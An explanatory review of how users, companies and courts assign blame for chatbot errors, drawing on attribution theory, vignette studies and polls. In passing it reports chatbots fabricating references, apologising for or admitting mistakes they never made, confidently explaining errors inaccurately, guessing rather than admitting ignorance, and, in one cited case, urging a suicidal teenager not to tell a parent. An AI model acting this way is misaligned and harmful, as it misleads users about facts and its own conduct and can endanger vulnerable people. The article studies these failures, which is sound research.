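# Whom users blame for chatbot errors, and what follows for accountability and trust repair

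## The parties who can be blamed when a chatbot is wrong

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Most current ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. Chatbots sometimes give wrong answers, and users may blame the program, a company behind it, or only themselves. Psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers study where that blame goes. It affects whether people keep using a chatbot after it has failed them, and who has to put the damage right.

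### One invented reference

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on apologies that used a scenario in which a user called Alice asks a chatbot for a reference on mindfulness and productivity. The chatbot gives her an article by J. Smith and R. Brown, with journal, volume, issue and page numbers. Alice looks for the article and finds that it does not exist.

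Suppose a chatbot on a university library's website gives a false reference to Alice, who works in a hospital's personnel office. She copies it into a briefing without checking it, and her manager, who does not check it either, pays for a staff mindfulness course partly because of it. The model could be blamed because it generated the reference. The developer, the company that trains the model, decided how to train and test it. The deployer, the organisation that offers the chatbot to users (here the library), made it available to the public and wrote any warning that appears beside it. One firm is often both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. Alice, her manager and the librarian who recommended the chatbot to her could also be blamed.

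When invented references turn up in a scientific paper, editors and reviewers are also among the people who might have stopped the error. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references and estimated that 146,932 were invented in 2025 alone, across four collections of papers. That figure is the excess of untraceable references over the rate before chatbots, so it cannot show which author copied what from where. Typically, a paper had a few fakes scattered among genuine references. Moderators at arXiv, a server for papers not yet peer reviewed, let through an estimated 78.8% of the fakes, though auditing reference lists is not their job. Among biology preprints later published in journals, 85.3% of the fakes remained.

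Part of the problem with citations that chatbots make up is that they look real. In an early test by Walters and Wilder, which *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises, 55% of citations from GPT-3.5 and 18% from GPT-4 were fabricated, often with real researchers' names attached to made-up titles. Both models are long out of date, but fabricated citations still pass as real. A chatbot can also cite a genuine paper but get its authors, year or journal wrong, which *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes from outright fabrication.

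### Attribution, blame, accountability and liability

Attribution is a person's explanation of who or what caused an event. Blame is a judgment that someone or something is at fault for a bad outcome, and being at fault requires more than having caused the outcome. Alice may well attribute the false reference to the model and still blame herself, because she could have looked it up. Her manager, who has never heard of the library's chatbot, attributes the error to Alice and blames her too.

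The accountable party must explain an error, put it right and bear the consequences. A model can generate an apology, but it has no money for a refund and no job to lose, so a person or an organisation must be accountable however much people blame the machine. In scientific publishing, the author is accountable. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) treats unchecked, non-existent references as a form of fabrication, equivalent to the falsification that the professional societies IEEE and ACM class as misconduct. In *Ask ChatGPT*, Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) likewise hold that ordinary users "remain fully responsible for the final content".

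Expecting users to catch a chatbot's errors is a heavy demand. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers, even though their task was to judge the answers. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that a fluent model and a reader taking shortcuts produce the error jointly. Blaming the user is easier to justify when the chatbot invents a reference, because a search can usually show whether the article exists. A wrong dosage or a subtly bad legal argument is much harder for the user to detect.

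Liability, the legal duty to pay for or remedy a harm, may not fall on the party who is blamed. Alice's employer might reprimand her and sue nobody. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) discusses the Nippon Life case, in which the claim is against the developer, OpenAI.

### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

Wang and Kantarcioglu explain that a model learns from its training text how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. It picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it, and repeats until it reaches a marker that ends the answer. References are easy to generate this way because surnames, a year, a title, a journal and a volume number follow one another predictably, whether or not the article exists.

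Better training data would not fully cure this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that the first stage of training produces errors even when the training text contains none. Their argument runs through a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model that generates text can also do this sorting, by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. An inequality then ties the two kinds of mistake together:

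generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible errors. The ratio of V's size to E's is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and it should be small after the first stage of training. When both terms are small, a model that is bad at telling valid statements from errors must also generate falsehoods.

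Models are bad at sorting true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. Nothing in a person's name predicts their birthday, so a model has little basis for getting a birthday right if the training text mentions it only once. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The same seems to be true of the titles of little-known works. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong.

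Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" but often doesn't, which the paper attributes to how the field scores models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point more on average than admitting ignorance. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, so this is largely a developer's account, and it attributes the problem to scoring rules that everybody uses, although developers still choose which scores to try to improve.

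*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. Human raters, whose judgments steer the later training, prefer responses that agree with them. And Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination, the field's name for plausible falsehoods of this sort, on every possible input. The proof does little to excuse developers, because a model can decline to answer. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the most correct answers, at 79%, while LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8%. Breadth of knowledge and the tendency to abstain seem to be separate properties, and a developer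 can presumably work on either.

### Why the chatbot's own explanation settles little

Alice will naturally ask the chatbot why it invented the article. The model generates its answer the same way it generated the reference, by continuing the conversation plausibly, and a plausible reply to an accusation is to admit fault.

ChatGPT can apologise for mistakes it never made. In the AI Weirdness blog post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the blogger started new conversations and complained about advice ChatGPT had never given. It apologised for recommending the trade of a cow for three beans. It also apologised for bad advice on when to plant radishes, claiming that the timing it had given was better suited to tomatoes or beans. Wang and Kantarcioglu also note that chatbots often wrongly admit mistakes when users challenge them. An admission is therefore weak evidence that there was an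 error, let alone of what caused it.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) studied how six models explained real errors in matching three handwritten exam answers to the ages and genders of their writers. In 603 sessions, Lee revealed the correct answer and asked the model to explain its error. Only four explanations attributed the error to the texts or the set-up. DeepSeek V4 was by far the most self-critical model, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations. Yet when it saw the answers with no added context, it was right only 23% of the time, the lowest rate of the six, while its average stated confidence was the highest, at 88%. Because the study used three short texts and counted keywords, it is weak evidence of how common this pattern is, but it does show that a model can explain its errors articulately despite very poor judgment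 on the same task.

Researchers dispute whether models have any access to their own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers planted a known concept in a model's internal activity, the model's self-report sometimes reflected it, but inconsistently. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that such reports may register only that something is unusual. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and any such ability narrow and unreliable. It adds that people have similar limits, citing experiments from the 1970s in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Even if models have some of this ability, Alice cannot tell an accurate report from an invented one. Researchers study these explanations because they may still change whom she blames.

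### Stated confidence and actual reliance

After the chatbot apologises, researchers can ask Alice to rate her trust in it on a scale, or they can watch whether she pastes in the next reference without looking it up. The rating measures trust as stated confidence, which is an attitude. Watching her measures trust as actual reliance, which is a behaviour.

Trust and reliance differ often enough that one cannot be used as a measure of the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and argue that trust ratings do not reveal whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Someone can also distrust a system and have to use it anyway. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students, who rated human teaching staff as more trustworthy but used the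 chatbot anyway because it was always available and nobody would judge them. "I use it way more than I probably should," one said. Because the sample was very small and reliance was mostly self-reported, the study is better at showing why trust and reliance might differ than by how much. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item trust scale that predicts people's intention to rely on a system, but this is not the same as observing whether they rely on it.

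This matters for trust repair, which is anything someone says or does after an error to restore a user's confidence in a system or reliance on it. After an apology, Alice might give a higher rating but still check every reference. That is arguably the best possible result given what the chatbot did, but a study that measured only her reliance would count it as a failure.

### Two meanings of "internal attribution"

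Psychologists call an attribution internal when it places the cause inside the party in question, which with a chatbot could be the user or the machine. When a study asks users why an error happened, an internal attribution can mean that they blame themselves, as in "I asked badly" or "I should have checked". In research on apologies, the term refers to the machine. Ashktorab and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, use it for agents that attribute a mistake to themselves rather than to the environment. A finding that internal attribution restores trust would therefore mean quite different things depending on which party the term refers to.

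From here on, self-blame means a user's view that the error was their own fault. An internal-attribution apology blames the error on the chatbot's own limits or faults, and an external-attribution apology blames it on something outside the chatbot. Some apologies are hard to classify. In another of the scenarios by Ashktorab and colleagues, the chatbot steers Alice towards nursing or teaching, and one of the apologies cites stereotypes "present in my training set". The training set was used to make the chatbot, but the stereotypes came from society at large. The apology doesn't mention the developer, who assembled the training set.

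### What each kind of evidence can show

Much of what researchers know about blame comes from vignette experiments, in which people judge a short written story whose details vary. In the experiment about Alice, the 162 participants read each exchange and chose between two apologies. In every exchange where participants could choose a real apology, Alice noticed the error, the repair worked and she left satisfied. Keeping these details fixed isolates the effect of the wording, but participants were choosing for an invented person and had nothing of their own at stake.

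Experiments in which a chatbot actually fails the participant can measure what people do next, including whether they take its advice again. However, the researchers usually plant the error, and a participant who loses a few points in a study has less at stake than someone who has paid for a mindfulness course. Surveys reach far more people, but they record what people say about responsibility in general, which may differ from what they would say when faced with a false reference. Interviews have small samples but bring out people's reasons and their folk theories, which are their informal explanations of how a system works.

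Recorded conversations come from real use and contain real errors. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they show what users say next but reveal little about users' private beliefs and later decisions. Users who silently blame themselves, or who decide that the chatbot is useless and close the window, leave no complaint to count.

Court cases and formal complaints record who was held responsible for a harm. They cover only disputes that someone thought worth pursuing, and judges apply legal rules that may have little to do with how the injured person felt. If a court ordered the library to refund Alice's employer, the ruling would establish that the library was liable as the deployer, but not whether Alice had ever blamed anyone but herself.

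## Theories of how people assign blame, applied to machines

Psychologists developed most theories of blame by studying how people judge one another, so applying them to a chatbot takes some interpretation. Bernard Weiner's attribution theory is the most useful for predicting trust, because it links what people think caused a failure to what they expect next time.

### Weiner's three properties of a cause

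Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, argued that people sort the causes of success and failure by three properties. Locus is whether the cause lies inside the person or in the surroundings. Stability is whether it lasts, and controllability is whether someone could have chosen to change it. If a pupil fails maths because of low aptitude, the cause is internal, stable and uncontrollable. Skipping revision is also internal, but it is controllable and usually temporary. The theory concerns causes as people see them, so luck counts as stable for a gambler who believes they are a lucky person.

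Weiner concluded that people's expectations depend on the stability of a cause. If they think the cause will persist, they expect the same result again. People who fail at a game of skill usually expect to fail again, whereas people who lose at a game of chance often expect to win. Earlier psychologists had attributed this difference to locus, which is whether the cause lies inside or outside the person, but Weiner pointed out that skill and luck also differ in stability.

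Alice, who got an invented reference from a library's chatbot, might see any of these causes behind it:

| | Lasting cause | Temporary cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the chatbot | The model invents references whenever it lacks a real one | A faulty update, which the developer has since withdrawn |
| Outside the chatbot | The catalogue that the chatbot searches lacks most psychology journals | The catalogue was offline that afternoon |

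On Weiner's theory, an error that seems built into the chatbot should lower a user's expectations more than a faulty update or a brief outage, but not necessarily more than a permanent gap in the catalogue it searches. Locus, meaning whether the cause lies inside or outside the chatbot, should still affect what the user does next, since switching to another chatbot might avoid a built-in flaw but not a gap in a catalogue that both search. Weiner cites a similar result for faulty products (Folkes, 1984). Consumers who attributed the fault to a lasting cause, such as a bad company, expected more trouble and wanted a refund, while those who attributed it to a bad shipment preferred an exchange.

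If Alice blames the error on her own poor prompt, she attributes it to a temporary cause that she controls. Her expectations of the chatbot should therefore hardly change, and she may check the next reference no more carefully than the last one.

Controllability affects people's emotions more than their expectations. People tend to feel anger when someone could have controlled the cause of a misfortune and pity when nobody could. By 2004, 39 studies of helping, with nearly 8,000 participants in total, had tested this idea and mostly supported it (Reisenzein, 2014). Alice would presumably be angrier if she learned that the library had switched off an automatic reference check to save money.

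The evidence on expectations is consistent, but Weiner conceded in 1985 that none of the studies was definitive, and many used students and imagined tasks. In a later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, he described the main findings as "definitively replicable". Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, applied the contrast between lack of ability and lack of effort to robots. Weiner also left open whether people sort causes by how widely they apply, which other theorists had proposed but no empirical study had found. This question matters a lot for general-purpose chatbots, because a user who finds one false reference might or might not also doubt the chatbot's arithmetic.

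### The Path Model of Blame

Alice can expect more false references without blaming anybody for them. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out what else has to happen. In their account blame is aimed at a person or group, and it needs grounds. People accept "I'm just angry, I don't know why", but they don't accept "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why". The Path Model describes how someone arrives at those grounds:

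1. The person notices an event that violates a norm.
2. The person looks for an agent who caused it. If there is none, they may feel angry or worried, but they have nobody to blame.
3. The person judges whether the agent brought the event about intentionally.
4. If so, the person considers the agent's reasons. Good reasons leave little blame and bad ones leave a great deal.
5. If not, the person considers whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have prevented it (capacity). Capacity covers both foreseeing the event and having the means to stop it, and blame requires obligation as well as capacity.

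People usually judge an agent's obligation before its capacity because judging obligation takes less information. They already know that drivers must avoid pedestrians, but they need more facts to work out whether a particular driver could have stopped. This order is only a default, so someone who already knows the agent's reasons can skip the earlier steps. Much of the process may also be automatic.

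Malle and colleagues had more evidence for some steps of their model than for others. In one experiment they cite, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to seat belts the driver could have put on. They had little direct evidence about obligation, because most experiments used stories in which the agent clearly had a duty. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, have since tested the model's factors on mock jurors judging harms involving AI.

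In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman replied to Malle and colleagues that blame and reasoning about causes may influence each other. A manager already annoyed with Alice could easily think of more and more things she might have done differently.

### The false reference, party by party

The model generated the reference, but Malle and colleagues argue that an agent can be blamed only if the norm applies to it and it can understand norms and intentionally adjust its behaviour. Someone who regards the model as elaborate autocomplete will therefore look for someone to blame among the people involved. Someone who thinks it can tell a real reference from a false one will probably conclude that it should have looked the article up or declined to answer. How much people blame the model therefore depends on what they think it can do, and researchers themselves disagree about that.

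The Path Model allows groups to be agents, so a company can be one. Nobody at the developer intended to give Alice this reference, so blame depends on the developer's obligation and capacity to prevent it. Its role as maker suggests an obligation. It could also foresee that the model would invent some references, and it could have trained the model to admit ignorance more often. But a critic might focus instead on the decision to release a model that was known to make things up. That decision was intentional, so the critic would weigh the company's reasons, which might include the model's usefulness to millions of people and a wish to beat a rival to market. Two people can therefore both blame the developer but disagree about what it did wrong.

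The library has an unusually strong obligation because people rely on it for references to real works. Although it cannot retrain the model, it could have tested the chatbot, checked each reference against the catalogue automatically, or decided not to offer the service.

Alice put the reference in her own briefing and could have checked it with a one-minute search. A warning beside the chatbot would probably increase her blame, because knowing about a risk can create an obligation to take care, as Malle and colleagues note. Hamilton found in 1986 that people assign stronger obligations, and more blame, to those higher up a hierarchy, such as Alice's manager. However, the manager didn't know that the reference came from a chatbot and so had less reason to suspect it. The librarian who recommended the chatbot to Alice contributed least, unless they knew of earlier false references.

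Self-blame can follow the same path. Malle and colleagues cite studies in which victims of severe accidents and sexual assault often blamed themselves because they believed they could have prevented what happened. Alice's thought that she could have looked up the reference has the same form.

### Self-serving bias

Alice may also resist that thought because of self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on something else. If she has this bias, she will credit a good briefing to her skill at prompting and blame a bad one on the chatbot. *Do We Blame it on the Machine*, by Jia, Wu and Sundar, examined this idea, together with research on computers as social actors, for tasks that people share with technology.

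An early result suggests that the self-serving bias is not automatic. *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* describes a preliminary experiment with current and potential users of Microsoft's interface agents (software helpers). Users didn't always take credit for successes and blame the agent for failures, and the pattern depended on the kind of support the agent gave. These agents did far less than current chatbots, so the result is a reason to test the bias again but a weak guide to its size.

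The manager, the library and the developer each have reasons to place the blame elsewhere. Self-serving bias therefore predicts that they will disagree about whom to blame and that no one party will be the usual target.

### Mind perception and social rules

Whether people treat a chatbot as an agent depends partly on what kind of mind they see in it. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed surveys in which people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. A statistical analysis reduced 18 mental capacities to two dimensions: experience, which includes hunger, fear and pain, and agency, which includes self-control, memory and planning.

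The respondents also judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death. Deserving punishment correlated at 0.82 with agency but only 0.22 with experience, while reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. Users should therefore blame a chatbot more if it seems to plan, and be more reluctant to harm it if it seems to suffer. The correlations rest on only 13 characters, just one of them a machine. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, called it premature to conclude that people divide mental life into agency and experience, because comparing characters may show how people tell beings apart but not how they think about mental life itself.

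People's moral judgments of current AI systems depend on more than the minds they see in them. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Yet they generally gave the AI systems higher scores for moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, than for mental capacities. Of the AI systems, a Tesla self-driving car scored highest for moral agency, level with a chimpanzee and below a corporation. Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, scored highest for planning and self-control but relatively low for moral agency. People may be considering how much damage a system can do as well as how clever it seems.

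People may also apply social habits to machines without believing that the machines have minds. The communication researcher Clifford Nass and his co-workers proposed that computers are social actors, meaning that people follow the same social rules with computers as with one another. They reported, for instance, that people apply norms of politeness to computers. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) argued that people apply such rules "mindlessly", and it rejected anthropomorphism as the explanation. On this view, Alice could accept the chatbot's apology graciously while being sure that it has no feelings.

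Alternatively, users may be thinking of the people behind the computer. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested this in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. All participants had the same interaction with a computer, but some were told they were dealing with the computer and others with its programmers. If users think of the programmers anyway, the two groups should respond alike. The answer helps determine whether an angry message to a chatbot is also a complaint about its developer.

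### Algorithm aversion

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their experiments, people were less willing to bet on a statistical model after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

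One explanation, based on Weiner's theory, is that people may attribute a human's mistake to something temporary, such as tiredness or inexperience, but an algorithm's mistake to the way it works, which they expect to stay the same. But a chatbot's answers to the same question vary, and its replies include promises to do better, so users might see its errors as temporary lapses even if its tendency to invent references is permanent.

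Algorithm aversion concerns reliance and need not involve blame, since a person can stop using a bad forecasting model without blaming it. Algorithm aversion also fits poorly with the claim that computers are social actors, because people who apply the same rules to computers and to one another should forgive both equally.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Philosophers ask instead whom people can fairly blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. An operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying what a device will do. A user who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle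 explodes.

Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The executive had no control over the lift, and the manufacturer could not have predicted its behaviour because it had changed its own settings during use. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, and calls this the responsibility gap.

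The argument only partly fits a false reference. Any engineer in the field could have predicted that the chatbot would invent some references, though not that it would credit an article to J. Smith and R. Brown. Matthias does not think a known error rate settles who is responsible for a particular error, but he allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a lift without properly advertising its dangers. That exception covers much of what people hold against chatbot companies. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap. The Irish Times (2023) reported that Matthias thinks closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

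People may blame someone even when nobody deserves it. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the remaining pumps. A *Los Angeles Times* headline less than two weeks later attributed the accident mainly to human error. Similarly, when Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion after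 the autopilot disconnected than on the iced-up speed sensors that had set off the disaster. Airbus had already begun to replace that type of sensor.

Operators do not always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. Its operators could not have seen that anything was wrong, and investigators had found the manufacturer at fault before the accidents became public. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators knew that something was wrong, and the system had, in a sense, worked as designed.

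Alice's position is closer to that of the operators at Three Mile Island. A notice telling users to check important information lets the company say that the chatbot worked as described, which leaves her to take the blame. But she had much more control than a pilot in a stalling aircraft, because she had time to search for the article. Elish's account fits better when the user has no practical way to check the answer. It rests on a few famous accidents and their coverage, mainly in the American press, so it describes a pattern but doesn't measure how common it is.

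### Whether a human-like chatbot draws more blame

The theories disagree most sharply about human-like design. If a chatbot has a name and talks about its plans, people may see more agency in it and so think it deserves blame. But they may also show it the patience they usually keep for human mistakes, or be reluctant to punish something that seems to have feelings. Research on robots has not settled the matter. *Who is responsible* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) cites one study in which people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency. In another, people blamed a robot almost as much as its human partner if the researchers described it as autonomous, but otherwise only about as much as the surroundings.

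Findings on whether people blame machines more than humans are just as mixed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, judged humans and AI about equally in healthcare, and blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same farming decision. The setting seems to matter at least as much as the kind of agent.

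It is also unclear whether blaming the machine takes blame away from people. Ladak and colleagues worry that blaming AI could deflect responsibility from developers, and Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which seeing a mind in an AI increased blame for the AI and reduced the human's accountability. The Path Model does not require this trade-off. Each agent has its own obligations and capacities, so Alice can blame the chatbot severely and the library just as severely.

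### Predictions that evidence can test

To separate the effects of stability and locus, researchers have to vary them independently. They could tell one group of users that the library's catalogue permanently lacks certain journals, and another group that the chatbot had a brief internal fault. If Weiner is right, the first group should expect more errors, even though the cause lies outside the chatbot. The opposite result would suggest that people lose trust in whatever seems to be at fault, even if the fault is brief.

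The Path Model implies that people should blame the library more if they learn that it had ignored complaints about false references, and blame Alice less if they learn that she had no practical way to check. If they blame her just as much, Elish's account looks stronger. If they blame her less, crumple zones may arise partly because onlookers overestimate what the operator could have done.

Researchers can test for self-serving bias by comparing users with onlookers who see the same exchange. If the bias is present, users should blame the chatbot more than onlookers do after a failure and credit it less after a success. Researchers can test for politeness by having some users give their opinion to the chatbot that made the error and others give it on a separate form. If people treat chatbots as social actors, they should report less blame when they answer the chatbot.

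A test of human-like design should distinguish signs of planning from signs of feeling, since mind perception theory links planning to blame and feeling to protection. It should also measure blame and reliance separately, because people can forgive a chatbot and still stop using it. Researchers need a separate blame scale for each party to find out whether blaming the machine reduces blame for the company. If people had to divide 100 points among the parties, giving more to the machine would automatically leave less for the others.

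## What users say in surveys and interviews

When pollsters ask who is to blame for a chatbot's false answer, most people name a company. The wording of the question strongly affects which company they name and how often they name the chatbot instead. Interviewers hear from fewer people but can learn how those people think the error happened, which ought to affect whom they blame.

### Polls about a company's chatbot

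YouGov, a polling firm, asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who is most to blame when an AI chatbot gives inaccurate information. Most (54%) chose "the company using the chatbot", and 26% chose "the developer of the company's chatbot". Only 3% blamed customers, and another 3% blamed nobody. The poll appears to date from 2024, because YouGov introduced it with the recent story of an airline whose chatbot had promised a passenger a discount that wasn't available.

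These answers assume a business that uses a chatbot to deal with its customers, so the deployer is easy to identify and is a different company from the developer. The poll cannot show whom someone would blame after using ChatGPT to plan a holiday, because OpenAI is both developer and deployer. It applies better to Alice, who got her false reference from a chatbot on a library's website. Most respondents would presumably blame the library before the developer. The chatbot itself was not among the answers that YouGov reported. Those answers add up to 86%, so some respondents may have wanted to blame a party that wasn't listed, or had no opinion.

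YouGov also asked whether people generally hold companies responsible for incorrect information given by their chatbots, customer service staff and websites. Across all markets, 71% did for chatbots, 76% for staff and 79% for websites. The American figures were even closer together, at 74%, 76% and 79%. People seem to hold a company to much the same standard whichever source the information comes from, so a company that replaces its staff with a chatbot should not expect customers to blame it much less.

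Answers varied more by country than by channel. In Great Britain, 81% held companies responsible for their chatbots' errors, compared with 57% in France, 63% in India and 64% in Germany. The difference probably has little to do with chatbots, because the French were also the least likely to hold companies responsible for their websites, at 67%, and the British the most likely, at 88%.

### Surveys of people who use chatbots

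Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who used ChatGPT and believed it had given them deceptive answers. About half (50.45%) held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible, 21.36% ChatGPT itself, and 10% users. These respondents chose users about three times as often as YouGov's respondents chose customers. The difference makes some sense, since people who write their own prompts have more influence over the answer than an airline passenger who asks about a discount.

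"Deceptive" answers in this survey included several kinds of problem. The most common was oversimplification, which 54% of respondents reported, while only 16% reported fabricated stories. Someone who blames the designers for a shallow summary may not blame them for an invented reference. Respondents who thought they received deceptive answers very often were more likely to hold the designers responsible, while those who rarely noticed any tended to name the company. Frequent errors may make people suspect a design flaw, or people who already distrust the designers may notice more errors.

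After a deceptive answer, 54.1% of these users carried on using ChatGPT as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. Zhan and colleagues related these choices to age, gender and several habits, but not to whom people held responsible, so their survey can't show whether users who blame ChatGPT are more likely to stop using it.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) asked 960 Americans an open question about who should address the potential harms of generative AI. Regulators and government came up in 48.9% of answers, AI companies in 46.7%, end users in 11.6% and the general public in 7.1%. People could name several parties, and 29.5% wanted a shared effort.

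Responsibility for fixing a problem is different from blame for causing it. People expect the fire brigade to put out fires it did not start, and many participants wanted government mainly to make AI companies behave. One participant named the companies because "They built it", which would be an equally good reason to blame them. Results on this question also conflict. Li and colleagues cite a survey by David and colleagues in which American adults assigned significantly more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations.

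Li and colleagues also had participants imagine using a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one scenario, Waso cites a nonexistent local law that entitles the user to move a fence by two feet. In another, it suggests a recipe containing nuts for a guest who is allergic to them. Participants readily thought of made-up answers (26.7% of responses) and poor-quality ones (27.8%), but they rarely mentioned how developers collect data or whether they disclose a model's limits. People can't blame developers for decisions they don't know about, so this gap may shift blame towards the parties they can see. One participant said, "It's really the user's responsibility to understand what limitations generative AI has". Li and colleagues thought this might be too much to expect of users, because there is little accessible information about those limits.

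Li and colleagues recruited participants online with a notice about attitudes to generative AI. The participants knew chatbots unusually well, and 93% already used at least one generative AI tool, so the survey is weak evidence of what people who never use chatbots think.

The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* describes another recent poll, in which 79% of respondents said companies "definitely" or "probably" should be legally liable. The article is about severe harm, such as when a chatbot urges a suicidal teenager not to tell a parent. Respondents might be much less supportive of lawsuits over a reference the chatbot made up, and their support for a right to sue doesn't show how much they would blame the company.

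### Surveys and posts in which people blame the AI

In *Exploring How Users Attribute Responsibilities Across Different Stakeholders in Human-AI Interaction*, Chen, Tsai and Yuan (2024) got a very different result from YouGov's. They surveyed 1,173 people about recommendations on YouTube Kids, Google's video app for children, and found that people consistently assigned more ethical responsibility to the AI than to companies or developers.

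Respondents may have chosen the AI partly because it was one of the options. The task also differs, since a recommendation system picks the next video without being asked, whereas an airline's chatbot gives information in the airline's name. The result is less damning for the AI than it looks, because people also held it most responsible when the recommendations were normal and there was nothing to blame it for. Some respondents may have taken "responsible" to mean "the one that did it", which need not imply fault.

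Surveys give people a list of parties to blame, and researchers can avoid this by studying what people write unprompted. Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2023), in *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems*, collected Twitter posts about well-known incidents, including ones involving a British algorithm that predicted exam grades and a self-driving Uber that killed someone. They found 563 posts that attributed responsibility. The algorithm received 28% of the attributions, the company 13%, the government 12% and users of the systems only 6%.

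These incidents did not involve chatbots, and the people posting were mostly onlookers. It is also hard to know what people mean when they blame an algorithm. "The algorithm is biased" could be a complaint about the machine or about whoever built it and decided to use it. A survey answer that blames "the AI" is ambiguous in the same way.

### Reasons people give in interviews

Zhan and colleagues interviewed 12 of their survey respondents in January and February 2024. Nine said that ChatGPT should not bear the responsibility because it has no consciousness and so did not deceive anyone intentionally. "I take it as incompetence," one said. Eight held the developers responsible, five the hosting platform and four the users. The researchers used "developers" to mean OpenAI's engineers and "hosting platform" to mean OpenAI itself, so most of this blame went to OpenAI and its engineers.

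Some interviewees distinguished the engineers from the company. One thought that the platform decides what ChatGPT says and that the engineers "don't have any control over it". Another compared OpenAI to eBay and Amazon, which this person expected to take responsibility for what appears on their sites. Ashktorab and colleagues similarly concluded from their study of apologies that users see responsibility within AI systems as "more granular and actor-specific" than earlier research on robots had suggested.

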